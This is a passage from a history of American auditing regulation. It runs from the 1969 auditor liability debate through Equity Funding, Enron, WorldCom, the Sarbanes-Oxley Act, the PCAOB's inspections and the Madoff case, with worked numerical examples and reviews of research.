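*Federal Criminal and Administrative Controls for Auditors*, a law review note published in 1969 while the appeal was pending, found only five federal criminal cases against auditors. It argued that an auditor who meets professional standards acts in good faith and should face no criminal liability, and warned that courts might stretch the word "wilful" to cover carelessness. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (1969), formerly the American Institute of Accountants, asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the Court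 declined.

The note's warning was reasonable in general but did not fit these facts well, because the defendants admitted they had known about Roth's borrowing before they signed. Read together, the two cases leave the profession to decide how thoroughly an auditor must investigate, but do not allow it to permit him to hide what he finds.

The case also complicates DeAngelo's argument that a large firm will protect its reputation by standing up to clients, because concern for reputation can also lead an auditor to hide its own past mistakes. Continental was too small a client to pressure Lybrand, and none of the defendants stood to profit. The government argued that they wanted to protect Lybrand's reputation by concealing its failure to act on Roth's loans in earlier years.

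### The limit on suits for carelessness

Section 11 covered only registered offerings. Investors who bought shares in ordinary trading increasingly sued under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that carelessness was not enough for such a suit, rejecting the view of several appeals courts.

Leston Nay, the president of a small Chicago brokerage, persuaded customers to invest in high-yielding "escrow" accounts. They wrote cheques to him personally or to his bank, and he kept the money. The accounts never appeared in the brokerage's books. The scheme ran from 1942 to 1966 and came to light in 1968, when Nay killed himself and left a note. His customers sued Ernst & Ernst, which had audited the brokerage for more than 20 years. They accused the firm of "inexcusable negligence", not fraud,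 for failing to discover that nobody but Nay could open his mail. They argued that reporting this odd rule would have led investigators to the scheme.

The Supreme Court ruled for the auditors by six votes to two. The 1934 act banned any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance", and the justices read those words as describing deliberate wrongdoing. They added that Congress had attached strict conditions to suits for carelessness under the 1933 act, and that investors could avoid those conditions if Rule 10b-5 also covered carelessness. The court left open whether recklessness was enough, and lower courts later decided that it was.

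For most trading, federal law had therefore ended up close to the rule Cardozo set in 1931. The investors had a hard case anyway, because they admitted that they had not relied on anything Ernst & Ernst wrote.

### Equity Funding's invented policyholders

The largest accounting scandal of these years, at Equity Funding Corporation of America, broke in the spring of 1973. The company sold mutual funds combined with life insurance. Customers bought shares in a fund and borrowed against them to pay their insurance premiums, hoping that the fund would earn more than the loan cost. According to MoneyWeek's *Great frauds in history*, the company started by exaggerating its revenues. After acquiring its own insurers, it began inventing policies and selling them to reinsurers, companies that take on risks from other insurers.

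A reinsurer would pay cash upfront for the right to most of a policy's future premiums. Suppose it pays $180 for a policy with a $100 annual premium and expects $90 of that premium every year afterwards. If the policyholder does not exist, Equity Funding has to pay the $90 itself, and the easiest way to raise the money is to invent more policyholders. In this simplified example, it sells 1,000 false policies for $180,000 in the first year, then invents only enough new ones each year to pay what it owes.

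| Year | False policies already sold | Premiums due to reinsurers | New false policies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | $90,000 | 500 |
| 3 | 1,500 | $135,000 | 750 |
| 4 | 2,250 | $202,500 | 1,125 |

The number of false policies grew by half each year without bringing in any new money. By 1973, about 60,000 of the insurance subsidiary's roughly 97,000 policies were false, with a face value of about $2 billion. When auditors asked for the files behind a sample of policies, employees stayed late to forge them.

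A former employee, Ronald Secrist, exposed the fraud in March 1973 by telling New York's insurance regulators and a securities analyst, Raymond Dirks. According to Garrett (1973), then chairman of the SEC, a California insurance official told the agency's Los Angeles staff on 9 March about a report from New York concerning a former employee. Dirks questioned other employees, urged the *Wall Street Journal* to investigate, and told clients, some of whom sold their shares. The SEC later brought proceedings over sales that March by five firms. By April, when the company filed for bankruptcy, *Time* was reporting that officers had also sold stock on inside information.

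Equity Funding had four outside directors, according to Fortune's *Those Daring Young Con Men of Equity Funding*. The parent company's longtime auditor was a small firm that had merged into a larger one in 1972. Haskins & Sells, Colonel Carter's old firm, had audited the life insurance subsidiary for 1971. A jury later convicted three of the parent company's auditors.

McKesson's treasurer and Secrist both worked inside the companies they exposed, and in both frauds the auditors had accepted forged papers. Writing to a random sample of policyholders, at addresses the auditors had verified themselves, would have been a much stronger test than reading files the company supplied. Equity Funding was therefore more a failure to apply an old lesson than a sign that new rules were needed. But it also made Congress more willing to ask whether auditors should look harder for fraud.

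### Secret funds and the 1977 act

The Watergate investigations found that companies had made illegal political contributions from secret funds, a problem that better audits of the accounts could not easily fix. The SEC then encouraged companies to come forward, and more than 400 admitted to questionable or illegal payments totalling more than $300 million. Many of these payments were bribes to foreign officials.

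Suppose a company with profits of $100 million pays a $50,000 bribe and records it as a consultant's fee. The payment reduces profit by the same amount under either name, so the reported profit is correct. Even a $50,000 error would be too small to influence an investor. An auditor could therefore give a clean opinion on the accounts even though the company's officers were falsifying its books and spending its money without the directors' knowledge.

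The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 banned bribery of foreign officials and also amended the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Companies that reported to the SEC had to keep books that described their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail, so a payment falsely recorded as a consultant's fee broke the law however small it was. They also had to maintain internal controls, which are procedures that keep records accurate and assets safe. These had to give reasonable assurance that, for example, employees spent money only as management had authorised, and that somebody regularly compared the recorded assets with the real ones.

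The act did not require management to report on whether the controls worked, or an auditor to check them. Auditors already studied a client's controls, but mainly to decide how much to test the accounts. In 1979 the SEC proposed that management publish a statement on controls and that an auditor examine it. Companies objected to the cost, and the SEC withdrew the proposal the following year. Investors therefore had no regular way to find out whether public companies were meeting their legal duty to maintain controls.

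### Congress, the Cohen Commission and peer review

Two congressional inquiries went further and questioned whether accountants should still regulate themselves. In 1976, a House subcommittee under John Moss of California urged the SEC to take a stronger role in setting accounting rules. Senate staff working for Lee Metcalf of Montana argued that the eight largest accounting firms dominated the profession's institute and the private bodies that wrote its rules. They recommended that the federal government set accounting and auditing standards itself.

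Metcalf's subcommittee was more cautious in its final report of November 1977 and gave the profession time to reform. It did claim, in a passage Wiesen quotes, that Congress had made no "thorough study" of independent auditing since passing the securities acts. In 1978, Moss introduced a bill to create a federal body that would register auditors of public companies, inspect their work and discipline them. The bill failed, but Congress adopted a similar design in 2002.

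The accountants' institute had already set up its own inquiry in 1974, the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, under the former SEC chairman Manuel Cohen. This commission asked Wiesen what Congress had intended in the 1930s. Its report, published after Cohen's death in 1977, described an "expectation gap" between what the public expected of auditors and what auditors thought their job was. The commission found that the public's expectations were mostly reasonable and that auditors had the greater responsibility for closing the gap, which accountants had tended to blame on the public's ignorance.

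The commission thought auditors should search for fraud and find what professional skill and care would normally uncover. It also recommended that management report on its controls and that auditors say whether they agreed. The institute's auditing standards moved slowly in this direction, and until 1988 they did not plainly require auditors to design an audit to give reasonable assurance of detecting material fraud.

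The profession's main offer to Congress was peer review. In 1977 the institute created a section for firms that audited public companies. Every three years, each member firm would have another firm examine its quality controls and a sample of its audits. A Public Oversight Board, made up mostly of prominent people from outside the profession, would oversee the reviews. Member firms also agreed to periodically change the partner in charge of each public-company audit.

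Peer review was a real improvement on 1933, when Carter said that the only check on his members was their own conscience. It gave firms an outside look at their methods from reviewers who knew auditing and could spot poor work quickly. But the firm under review chose and paid its reviewer, just as companies chose and paid their auditors. Reviewers also generally avoided audits that were the subject of lawsuits, which were the ones the public most wanted explained. Firms did not have to join at first, and the institute made membership a practical necessity for auditors of public companies only in 1990.

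### Savings and loans and the 1991 banking law

The next set of failures gave Congress a direct financial reason to care about controls. Savings and loan associations lent federally insured deposits, mainly to home buyers. In the early 1980s, rising interest rates ruined many of them, and looser rules let them make risky investments in commercial property. More than 1,000 failed between 1986 and 1995, costing taxpayers about $124 billion.

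In 1989 the GAO examined the last audits of 11 failed savings and loan associations in the Dallas region. It concluded that in six cases the auditors had not adequately examined or reported serious problems. The findings show that a clean opinion was weak protection for the deposit insurance fund, which had to pay if the auditor was wrong. Because the GAO picked failed institutions, its figures don't measure how often audits went wrong in general.

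The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 required larger banks and savings associations to have annual audits. Unlike the 1977 act, it also required management to report each year on whether the institution's controls over financial reporting were effective, and an independent accountant to attest to that report. Congress exempted institutions with less than $150 million of assets, and regulators raised the threshold to $500 million in 1993.

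Attesting to controls is different from auditing accounts. Suppose a bank requires two officers and an independent appraiser to approve every loan above $1 million. An auditor of the accounts checks whether the loans are worth the amounts on the balance sheet. To attest to the controls, he might take 40 large loans and look for the three approvals. If six loans lack the appraiser's approval, the control is not working, even if every borrower is still paying on time. The check can therefore expose a weakness before it causes a loss, which an audit of last year's figures often cannot do.

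An auditor also needs criteria for judging whether controls are effective. In 1992 a committee sponsored by five private accounting and finance organisations published such criteria in a general framework for internal control. The framework covered the attitude of senior managers, risk assessment, specific safeguards such as double signatures, the flow of information, and monitoring. Management and the auditor could then use the same criteria to judge a company's controls.

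Banks were an unusually good place to try requiring auditors to check controls, because they already had government examiners and the government stood to lose money when controls failed. Other public companies faced no such requirement until section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The 1991 law also required auditors to test whether banks complied with certain safety laws, but Congress repealed that requirement in 1996.

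### Reporting a client's lawbreaking

The 1970s argument over whether auditors should report a client's lawbreaking to the government ended in a compromise, which Congress wrote into the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. That law added section 10A to the 1934 act.

Section 10A requires every audit of a public company's accounts to include procedures designed to detect illegal acts that would directly and materially affect the figures. The audit must also include procedures to identify dealings with related parties, such as Roth's loans through Valley, and must assess whether the company can survive the next year. An auditor who comes across a possible illegal act must determine whether it probably happened and, unless it is clearly trivial, make sure that management and the board's audit committee know about it.

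The auditor goes further only if the act has a material effect on the accounts, management and the board have not dealt with it properly, and the failure is serious enough to change the audit opinion or make the auditor resign. He then reports formally to the board. If he reports on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by Tuesday and give him a copy of the notice. If he has not received the copy by then, he must send his own report to the SEC by Wednesday, even if he resigns. Investors cannot sue him over what that report says.

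This gave auditors a useful threat, because a board that ignored a serious crime would know the SEC would soon hear of it. But the conditions were strict, and the auditor decided whether the client had met them. An auditor who found a $50,000 bribe at a company with $100 million of profit would often report it only to the audit committee.

The same act made auditors harder to sue. Investors now had to set out facts that strongly suggested intent before they could obtain a company's documents, and an auditor who had not knowingly broken the law would usually pay only its own share of the damages. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ended private suits under Rule 10b-5 against those who helped someone else's fraud. It had left open in *Hochfelder* whether such suits were allowed.

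## Enron, WorldCom and the end of self-regulation, 2001 to 2007

At the end of the 1990s, accountants still wrote the auditing standards for public companies, and accounting firms checked one another through peer review. The SEC could bar an auditor from practising before it, but it had largely left oversight of accountants to their own institute, as Shorter (2002) explained in *Auditing and Accounting Regulation*.

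The large firms also sold more and more consulting to the companies they audited. In 2000 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, proposed banning much of this work. The firms and their allies in Congress resisted, and the SEC adopted weaker rules, which took effect in February 2001. Companies had to publish what they paid their auditors for audits and for other services, and an auditor could do no more than 40 per cent of a client's internal auditing. According to reports that Shorter cites, more than 700 companies restated their earnings between 2000 and the middle of 2002. The two largest scandals both involved clients of Arthur Andersen.

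### Enron's outside entities

Enron, a Houston energy trader, was the seventh-largest public company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. It had kept debts and losses out of its accounts by using special purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships set up for a particular deal. The accounting rule let Enron treat such an entity as separate from itself if an independent owner controlled the entity, contributed at least 3 per cent of its assets and kept that money at risk, according to *Report of Investigation*, by a committee of Enron's board (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002).

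Suppose an entity buys a $100 million power station from Enron with $3 million from an outside investor and a $97 million bank loan. If the investor controls the entity, Enron can record a sale and leave the loan off its balance sheet. If the investor puts in $1 million less and the bank lends $98 million, Enron must show the power station and the whole loan on its balance sheet.

Enron broke this rule in 1997 with Chewco, an entity managed by an Enron employee, Michael Kopper. Enron could not find an outside investor, so Chewco was funded almost entirely with borrowed money. Enron left it out of the accounts anyway, along with a larger partnership whose accounting treatment depended on Chewco's. In November 2001 Enron corrected this error and a similar one. The corrections cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $508 million, or about 19 per cent, and added $628 million to its reported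 debt for 2000.

Four later entities, the Raptors, supposedly protected Enron against falls in the value of its investments. Such protection normally works because someone else bears the loss, but the Raptors' main asset was Enron's own stock. In a hypothetical case, Enron owns $100 million of shares in an internet company, and an entity holding $60 million of Enron stock promises to cover any fall in their value. When the shares drop to $50 million, Enron records a $50 million loss and a $50 million claim on the entity, so its profit does not change. If Enron's stock then halves, the entity has $30 million to meet a $50 million debt. Even before Enron's stock fell, the entity would have been paying Enron with value that came from Enron.

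In the second half of 2000, the Raptors accounted for $532 million of Enron's $650 million pre-tax profit. Enron's share price then fell, and two of the four Raptors could no longer cover what they owed. Powers and colleagues concluded that such deals had inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion over about a year. Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, managed the partnership that supplied the Raptors' outside money and made at least $30 million from his partnerships' dealings with Enron.

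Enron had disclosed that these partnerships existed. Its annual report for 2000 covered them in a footnote of about a page, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) called "nearly unintelligible". In November 2001, after journalists had begun asking questions, Enron gave a much clearer account in nine pages.

### What Enron paid its auditor

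Andersen approved the accounting. According to Senate investigators, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. Andersen also charged $5.7 million over several years for advice on the Chewco and Fastow deals, so its auditors were judging transactions their own firm had helped design.

The auditors knew the accounting was risky. David Duncan, who led the Enron team, briefed the board's audit committee in February 1999. He wrote in his notes for the meeting that Andersen was "on board" with Enron's practices but that many of them "push limits". Two years later, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and the size of his deals, and decided to stay on. The next month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from overseeing the Enron work.

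At a Senate hearing, Senator Susan Collins asked Robert Jaedicke, who had chaired Enron's audit committee, whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management. He replied that auditors "would not last very long if they did that".

The Enron audit fits poorly with DeAngelo's argument that an audit firm with many clients will protect its reputation. Andersen took in about $9.3 billion worldwide in 2001, and Enron accounted for just over 0.5% of that, so by her reasoning Andersen should have been willing to lose Enron. But Duncan, the partner in charge, made many of the decisions, and his own standing in the firm depended heavily on this one client.

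Andersen rejected the Powers committee's findings. Its spokesman noted in the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron* that Enron's board had chosen the committee, and repeated Andersen's claim that Enron had withheld vital information about Chewco. The objection is partly valid, since one of the committee's three members had sat on Enron's board throughout and the committee saw only some of Andersen's papers. But it does not account for Duncan's notes or the partners' meeting, which Senate investigators established from Andersen's own documents.

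### The shredding

Andersen had already paid a record $7 million SEC fine in June 2001 over its audits of Waste Management, and it was under an order not to break the securities laws again. *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, by Clement, Wray and Collery, describes what happened next.

On 9 October 2001, an Andersen lawyer, Nancy Temple, noted that an SEC investigation of Enron was "highly probable". Andersen's policy was to keep only the papers that supported its final audit opinion and to destroy drafts and notes, but the Enron team had been ignoring it. Over the next two weeks, Temple and several partners urged the staff to follow the policy. But the policy also forbade destroying anything when a lawsuit or an SEC investigation threatened. By the time Duncan told his whole team to follow it, he knew that the SEC had asked Enron for documents.

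Andersen's staff deleted tens of thousands of emails and other files. The ABA Journal's *Of Motives and Memos* reports that they also destroyed more than two tons of paper. They stopped on 9 November, after the SEC served the firm with a subpoena.

A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of corruptly persuading its staff to destroy evidence. The judge fined it $500,000, but the loss of business hurt it more. Clients had been leaving since the indictment in March, and Andersen agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), holding that the trial judge had wrongly explained the crime to the jury. Legal experts told the New York Times that the ruling left open whether Andersen had acted with criminal intent.

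Arthur Andersen's collapse showed that an auditor's reputation can be worth more than any client, though the firm's indictment makes it hard to tell how many clients left because of its bad audits. The collapse also left only four large firms, which made prosecutors more reluctant to indict another. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had sold illegal tax shelters, it agreed to pay $456 million, and prosecutors deferred the criminal charge.

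### WorldCom's $560 million entry

WorldCom's fraud was much simpler. The company carried telephone calls and data, and its largest expense was line costs, the fees it paid other companies to use their networks. A company should deduct running costs like these from profit immediately. When it buys something that will last for years, such as a cable, it records an asset and deducts the cost gradually.

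*Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), by a committee of new WorldCom directors, traced how the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, used this distinction. In 1999 and 2000 he kept line costs down by drawing on money set aside for future bills. When those reserves ran low, he had his staff move line costs into the asset accounts.

WorldCom's entry for the second quarter of 2001 reduced line-cost expense by $560 million and increased property and equipment by the same amount. The company's cash did not change, but a pre-tax loss of $401 million became a profit of $159 million. The same method turned losses into profits in two later quarters.

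| Quarter | Pre-tax result without the entries | Line costs moved to assets | Reported pre-tax profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2001 | $401m loss | $560m | $159m |
| October to December 2001 | $440m loss | $841m | $401m |
| January to March 2002 | $578m loss | $818m | $240m |

The second column still includes WorldCom's other false entries, so it makes the company look better than it was. If WorldCom had written off the $560 million evenly over ten years, it would have charged only $14 million to each quarter. But WorldCom had new line costs the next quarter, so Sullivan needed another entry. In all, WorldCom made more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries between 1999 and 2002.

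These entries were poorly hidden. On 17 July 2001, more than two weeks after the quarter ended, WorldCom's staff posted one of exactly $560,000,000 without proper supporting documents. Beresford and colleagues found hundreds of large, round entries and could not understand how Andersen had missed them.

Andersen relied heavily on WorldCom's controls instead of testing the underlying records, but it had not tested the controls enough to justify this. It rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client but rated the risk of fraud no higher than moderate. WorldCom's managers repeatedly refused to give it access to the computerised ledger and altered some of the documents they gave it. Andersen never told the board's audit committee about these obstacles. British employees warned Andersen's London team that head office had told them to release $33.6 million of reserves that they thought were needed, but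 the American team seems to have accepted management's explanation. In *BarChris* in 1968, a judge had criticised auditors for doing the same.

### How internal auditors found it

Cynthia Cooper ran WorldCom's internal audit department, which mainly examined operations and reported largely to Sullivan. In May 2002, shortly after the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, resigned, her team began a review of capital spending. On 29 May a manager attributed a gap between two reports to "prepaid capacity", a term the auditors had never heard. He said it came to about $800 million a quarter but that he did not understand what it was.

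The controller, David Myers, suggested that Cooper's team spend its time elsewhere, and Sullivan asked them to wait until the third quarter. They carried on. Gene Morse, a manager on the team, got into the ledger and quickly found the first entry because it was a large, round number. On 17 June Cooper and a colleague went from office to office asking for the supporting documents. The accountant who had made one of the entries referred them to her superior, who referred them to Myers. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries and would not invent any.

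Cooper had already told a director and the partner at KPMG, which had recently replaced Andersen. Sullivan argued to the audit committee that the costs would produce revenue later and so should be expensed when that revenue came in. Some directors found this reasonable, but KPMG's partner did not. The board fired Sullivan, and WorldCom announced the false entries on 25 June. It filed for bankruptcy less than a month later. A jury convicted Ebbers of fraud in 2005.

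Someone inside the company exposed the fraud, as at McKesson & Robbins and Equity Funding. The outside auditor still mattered, because KPMG's refusal to accept Sullivan's theory made it very hard for the board to accept it.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

The House had passed a bill on auditors in April 2002. The Senate Banking Committee reported its own bill on 25 June, the day of WorldCom's announcement. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month later, by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate, and President Bush signed it on 30 July. Most of the Act's main provisions address failures at Enron or WorldCom.

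| Weakness | Provision |
|---|---|
| Accounting firms wrote their own standards and reviewed one another | Title I creates the PCAOB to oversee auditors of public companies |
| Andersen advised on deals that it then audited | Section 201 bans auditors from selling clients services such as bookkeeping, valuation, systems design and internal auditing |
| A partner's career could depend on one client | Section 203 makes the lead and reviewing partners leave a client after five years |
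| Managers could get a critical auditor removed | Section 301 makes a committee of independent directors hire, pay and oversee a listed company's auditor |
| Chief executives could blame their accountants | Section 302 makes the chief executive and chief financial officer certify every annual and quarterly report |
| WorldCom's staff made huge entries without documents | Section 404(a) makes management report each year on its financial controls, and 404(b) makes the auditor attest to that report |
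| WorldCom lent or guaranteed more than $400 million for Ebbers | Section 402 bans most company loans to directors and executives |
| Andersen shredded its files | Section 802 sets a prison term of up to 20 years for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation |

Under section 302, the two executives certify that they have read the report, that as far as they know it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. They must also have told the auditor and the audit committee about any fraud by managers. This makes ignorance a weaker excuse, but prosecutors still have to prove what an executive knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried for false certification, was acquitted in 2005, although several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

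Congress had required auditors to check large banks' internal controls in 1991, and Section 404 extended that requirement to public companies generally. At WorldCom, an auditor testing whether somebody had approved and documented each large entry would have had to look at the entries themselves, and an order from Sullivan would not have counted as documentation.

The rule on audit committees takes the choice of auditor away from the managers whose figures the auditor checks. It resembles the SEC's 1940 recommendation that directors who were not company officers should nominate the auditor. Enron's experience gives reason for caution, because its audit committee consisted of outside directors and its chairman had been an accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the chairman rarely had contact with Andersen outside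 official meetings, and that the other members it interviewed had never contacted the firm about Enron outside those meetings.

Congress also left companies paying their own auditors. Researchers have since tested other ways of paying them in experiments. Under the act, an audit firm can keep a client indefinitely as long as it changes the partners on the audit. Congress asked the GAO to study whether companies should have to change firms too. The GAO reported in 2003 that requiring this might not be the best way to strengthen independence, given the cost and the new auditor's unfamiliarity with the company. Carter had made a similar point about familiarity in 1933.

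### How the PCAOB works

Reformers had wanted a body like the PCAOB since the 1970s. Some leading accountants had agreed with part of the idea, but the rest of the profession resisted. *In the Arena*, a speech by a PCAOB board member, describes how John Biegler, then head of Price Waterhouse, urged that firms auditing public companies register with the SEC and submit to regular reviews.

The PCAOB is a private non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget and rules. Only two of them may be certified public accountants. Most of its money comes from fees on public companies and brokers, so the audit firms it inspects no longer pay their own reviewers, as they did under peer review.

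It has four main powers:

- A firm must register with it before auditing a public company.
- It writes the auditing standards for those audits. In 2003 it adopted the profession's existing standards as a starting point, then began to replace them.
- It inspects every year any firm that audits more than 100 public companies, and other firms with public clients at least once every three years.
- It can fine a firm or an accountant, or bar either from auditing public companies. The 2002 act set the maximum fine for a firm's intentional or reckless violations at $15 million.

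Inspectors pick some audits at random and others because they look risky. They read the auditor's working papers and examine how the firm supervises its staff. In an audit like WorldCom's, an inspector could ask why the auditors had tested so few entries at a company they rated a maximum risk. In 2025 the PCAOB made over 200 inspections and reviewed parts of more than 880 audits, according to *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*, a speech by another of its board members.

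Congress gave audit firms one important concession. The PCAOB publishes a report on each firm it inspects, but any criticism of the firm's quality controls stays secret unless the firm fails to fix the problem within a year. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix it, but companies choosing an auditor cannot see some of the most useful findings.

The SEC's first choice to chair the board, the former FBI director William Webster, had headed the audit committee of a company that dismissed its auditor after the auditor raised concerns about the company's controls. The SEC's chairman had not told the other commissioners this before they voted to appoint Webster, and both men resigned in November 2002.

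### Whether inspections improved audits

Both speeches claim that audits have improved greatly since 2002. The second cites a 2025 survey by the Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, in which 91 per cent of institutional investors said they trusted audited accounts. This is weak evidence, because the speakers were assessing their own organisation's work and investors had also trusted Enron's accounts.

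Researchers cannot isolate the effect of PCAOB inspections by comparing audits before and after 2002, because so much else changed at once, including section 404 and the fear that followed Andersen's collapse. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, instead compared foreign companies listed in the United States. Their auditors all had to register with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, kept its inspectors out. Two companies could therefore face the same American rules while the PCAOB could inspect only one of their auditors.

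Auditors that could be inspected warned more often that a client might not survive, and reported serious weaknesses in controls more often, than auditors in countries that kept inspectors out. Their clients also showed fewer signs of adjusting their profits. Because the comparison is based on whether inspectors could come, it suggests that the prospect of an inspection changes how auditors behave. The main doubt is whether the countries that kept inspectors out also differed in other ways that affected their auditors.

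In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) compared American companies already covered by the new oversight with those not yet covered. They could do this because the oversight reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. Share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news once a company's auditor came under public oversight. This result can be attributed to the oversight of auditors much more clearly than Binz and Graham's similar finding for the 1930s can.

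The new regime also drove out weak firms. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small auditors that left the public-company market after the act. Those firms had worse compliance records and worse reviews than the ones that stayed, and the auditors that took over their clients were more willing to issue warnings.

However, Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that companies did not choose or leave auditors in response to PCAOB reports. They argued that the public knew less about the quality of audit firms than it had under peer review, because the PCAOB kept its criticisms of quality controls secret and gave no overall verdict. Inspections can therefore make auditors more careful without helping anyone choose between them.

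All of these studies have to measure audit quality indirectly. An auditor who fears inspectors may issue more warnings to be safe, including some the client does not deserve. Daniel Aobdia (2019) compared 15 common academic measures with the deficiencies that PCAOB inspectors and the firms' own reviewers found, and only a few, such as later restatements, matched them well. The evidence that oversight changes auditors' behaviour is fairly strong, and some of it comes from investors' reactions, but nobody has shown how many frauds oversight has prevented.

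### Who finds corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees detected about 17 per cent of them, industry regulators and the press about 13 per cent each, auditors about 10 per cent, and the SEC about 7 per cent.

Employees had the best information about fraud but often suffered for reporting it. Of the employees who exposed fraud and were publicly named, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change. Rewards made a clear difference. In health care, where a whistleblower can claim part of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected whistleblowers from retaliation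 and required audit committees to set up a way to receive anonymous complaints, but it did not offer rewards.

The auditors' small share is a serious criticism of them, since examining the accounts is their job. But the study probably understates what auditors contribute, because its sample leaves out the frauds they prevent. An auditor may make a company correct a false figure before publication, or a manager may never attempt a fraud because an auditor might notice.

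The same three researchers later used Andersen's collapse to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. All of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the old accounts closely. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), they compared the frauds that emerged at these companies with those at other companies. They estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times, and that about a tenth of large public companies are committing securities fraud in any given year. The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more prone to fraud than other auditors' clients. If it is even roughly right, there is a good chance that a fraud an auditor overlooks will never be exposed. Armstrong had seen this weakness in the idea that reputation keeps auditors honest.

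### Correction or panic

Supporters of the act believe it corrected a conflict of interest. In their view, auditors had come to depend on the managers they were checking, and Congress stepped in because the profession had failed to deal with this. The Enron case supports this view, since Andersen had doubts, earned more from other services than from the audit, and removed a critic when the client asked. WorldCom supports it less well. Beresford and colleagues attributed that failure mainly to poor testing and to managers who obstructed the auditors, and a ban on consulting would not have made Andersen examine the ledger.

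In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), the law professor Roberta Romano argued that a panicked Congress, facing a falling stock market and an approaching election, had rushed through ideas that reformers had been promoting for years and ignored research suggesting that they would not work. Most studies of consulting by auditors had found no link with worse audits, and most studies of audit committees had found no benefit from making every member independent rather than just a majority. She proposed letting companies opt out of such rules.

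She was right that Congress hurried and paid little attention to this research, but the research was less decisive than she suggested. Companies began publishing their consulting fees under the SEC's new rule only in 2001, so much of the American evidence covered a year or two. A study of average companies can also miss a danger that appears at a few very large clients, such as Enron.

The argument that Congress acted in panic is weakest for the PCAOB, which was not among the provisions that Romano tested. Moss had introduced a bill for a similar body in 1978. The House passed its own version two months before WorldCom's announcement, and the SEC proposed another on 20 June 2002. The scandals produced the votes to enact an idea that was already 24 years old, and later studies of the PCAOB's inspections have been mostly favourable. Section 404 also had an older model, in banking law, but Congress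 spent little time on what it would mean for thousands of smaller companies, which soon asked for relief.

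## Exemptions, new duties and cutbacks since 2008

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis, gave the PCAOB authority over the auditors of stockbrokers. It also permanently exempted the smallest public companies from section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires an auditor to attest to a company's report on its internal controls. Since then, Congress and the SEC have added some checks and removed others.

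### Madoff's auditor

Bernard Madoff ran a New York brokerage that also managed clients' money. For years he sent clients statements listing trades he had never made, and paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits. When he confessed in December 2008, the statements showed balances of almost $65 billion. Clients had lost roughly $17 billion to $20 billion of the money they had put in.

Madoff's brokerage filed audited accounts, as federal rules required. Its auditor, Friehling & Horowitz, was a suburban firm with one active accountant, David Friehling. He had money invested with Madoff, so he was not independent, and he did very little auditing. In 2009 he pleaded guilty to securities fraud and other crimes, though he said he had not known that Madoff's business was a fraud.

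No one was reviewing Friehling's audits. He avoided peer review by telling the accountants' institute that he did none. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required brokers' auditors to register with the PCAOB, but the SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for auditors of privately owned brokerages like Madoff's. Registration alone might not have helped, because the PCAOB could not inspect audits of brokers until 2010.

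Madoff's statements listed billions of dollars of ordinary American securities. An auditor who asked the central depositories for these securities how many Madoff held would have learned that most did not exist. The auditors of McKesson & Robbins had neglected the same kind of outside check in the 1930s.

### Surprise examinations and brokers' auditors

In December 2009 the SEC tightened its custody rule, which covers investment advisers who hold clients' assets or have the power to take them. Many of these advisers now had to let an independent accountant conduct a surprise examination of the assets once a year.

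The accountant asks the bank that holds the clients' shares how many it has, and writes to a sample of clients to confirm what they own. If the adviser's records list a million shares of one company but the bank has only 400,000, the accountant must tell the SEC within one business day. If the adviser or an affiliate holds the assets itself, as Madoff did, the PCAOB must also register and regularly inspect the accountant, and the adviser needs a yearly report on its controls over the assets.

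The SEC had first proposed surprise examinations for thousands of advisers whose only power over clients' money was to deduct their own fees, but it dropped the idea after the advisers objected to the cost. It also let investment funds skip the examination if they gave investors annual accounts audited by a firm that the PCAOB inspects.

The PCAOB began inspecting brokers' auditors in 2011. Its first report covered 23 audits by ten firms and found deficiencies in every audit. The sample was too small to represent the whole industry, but it suggests that careless auditing of brokers went well beyond Friehling.

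### Companies whose auditors nobody could inspect

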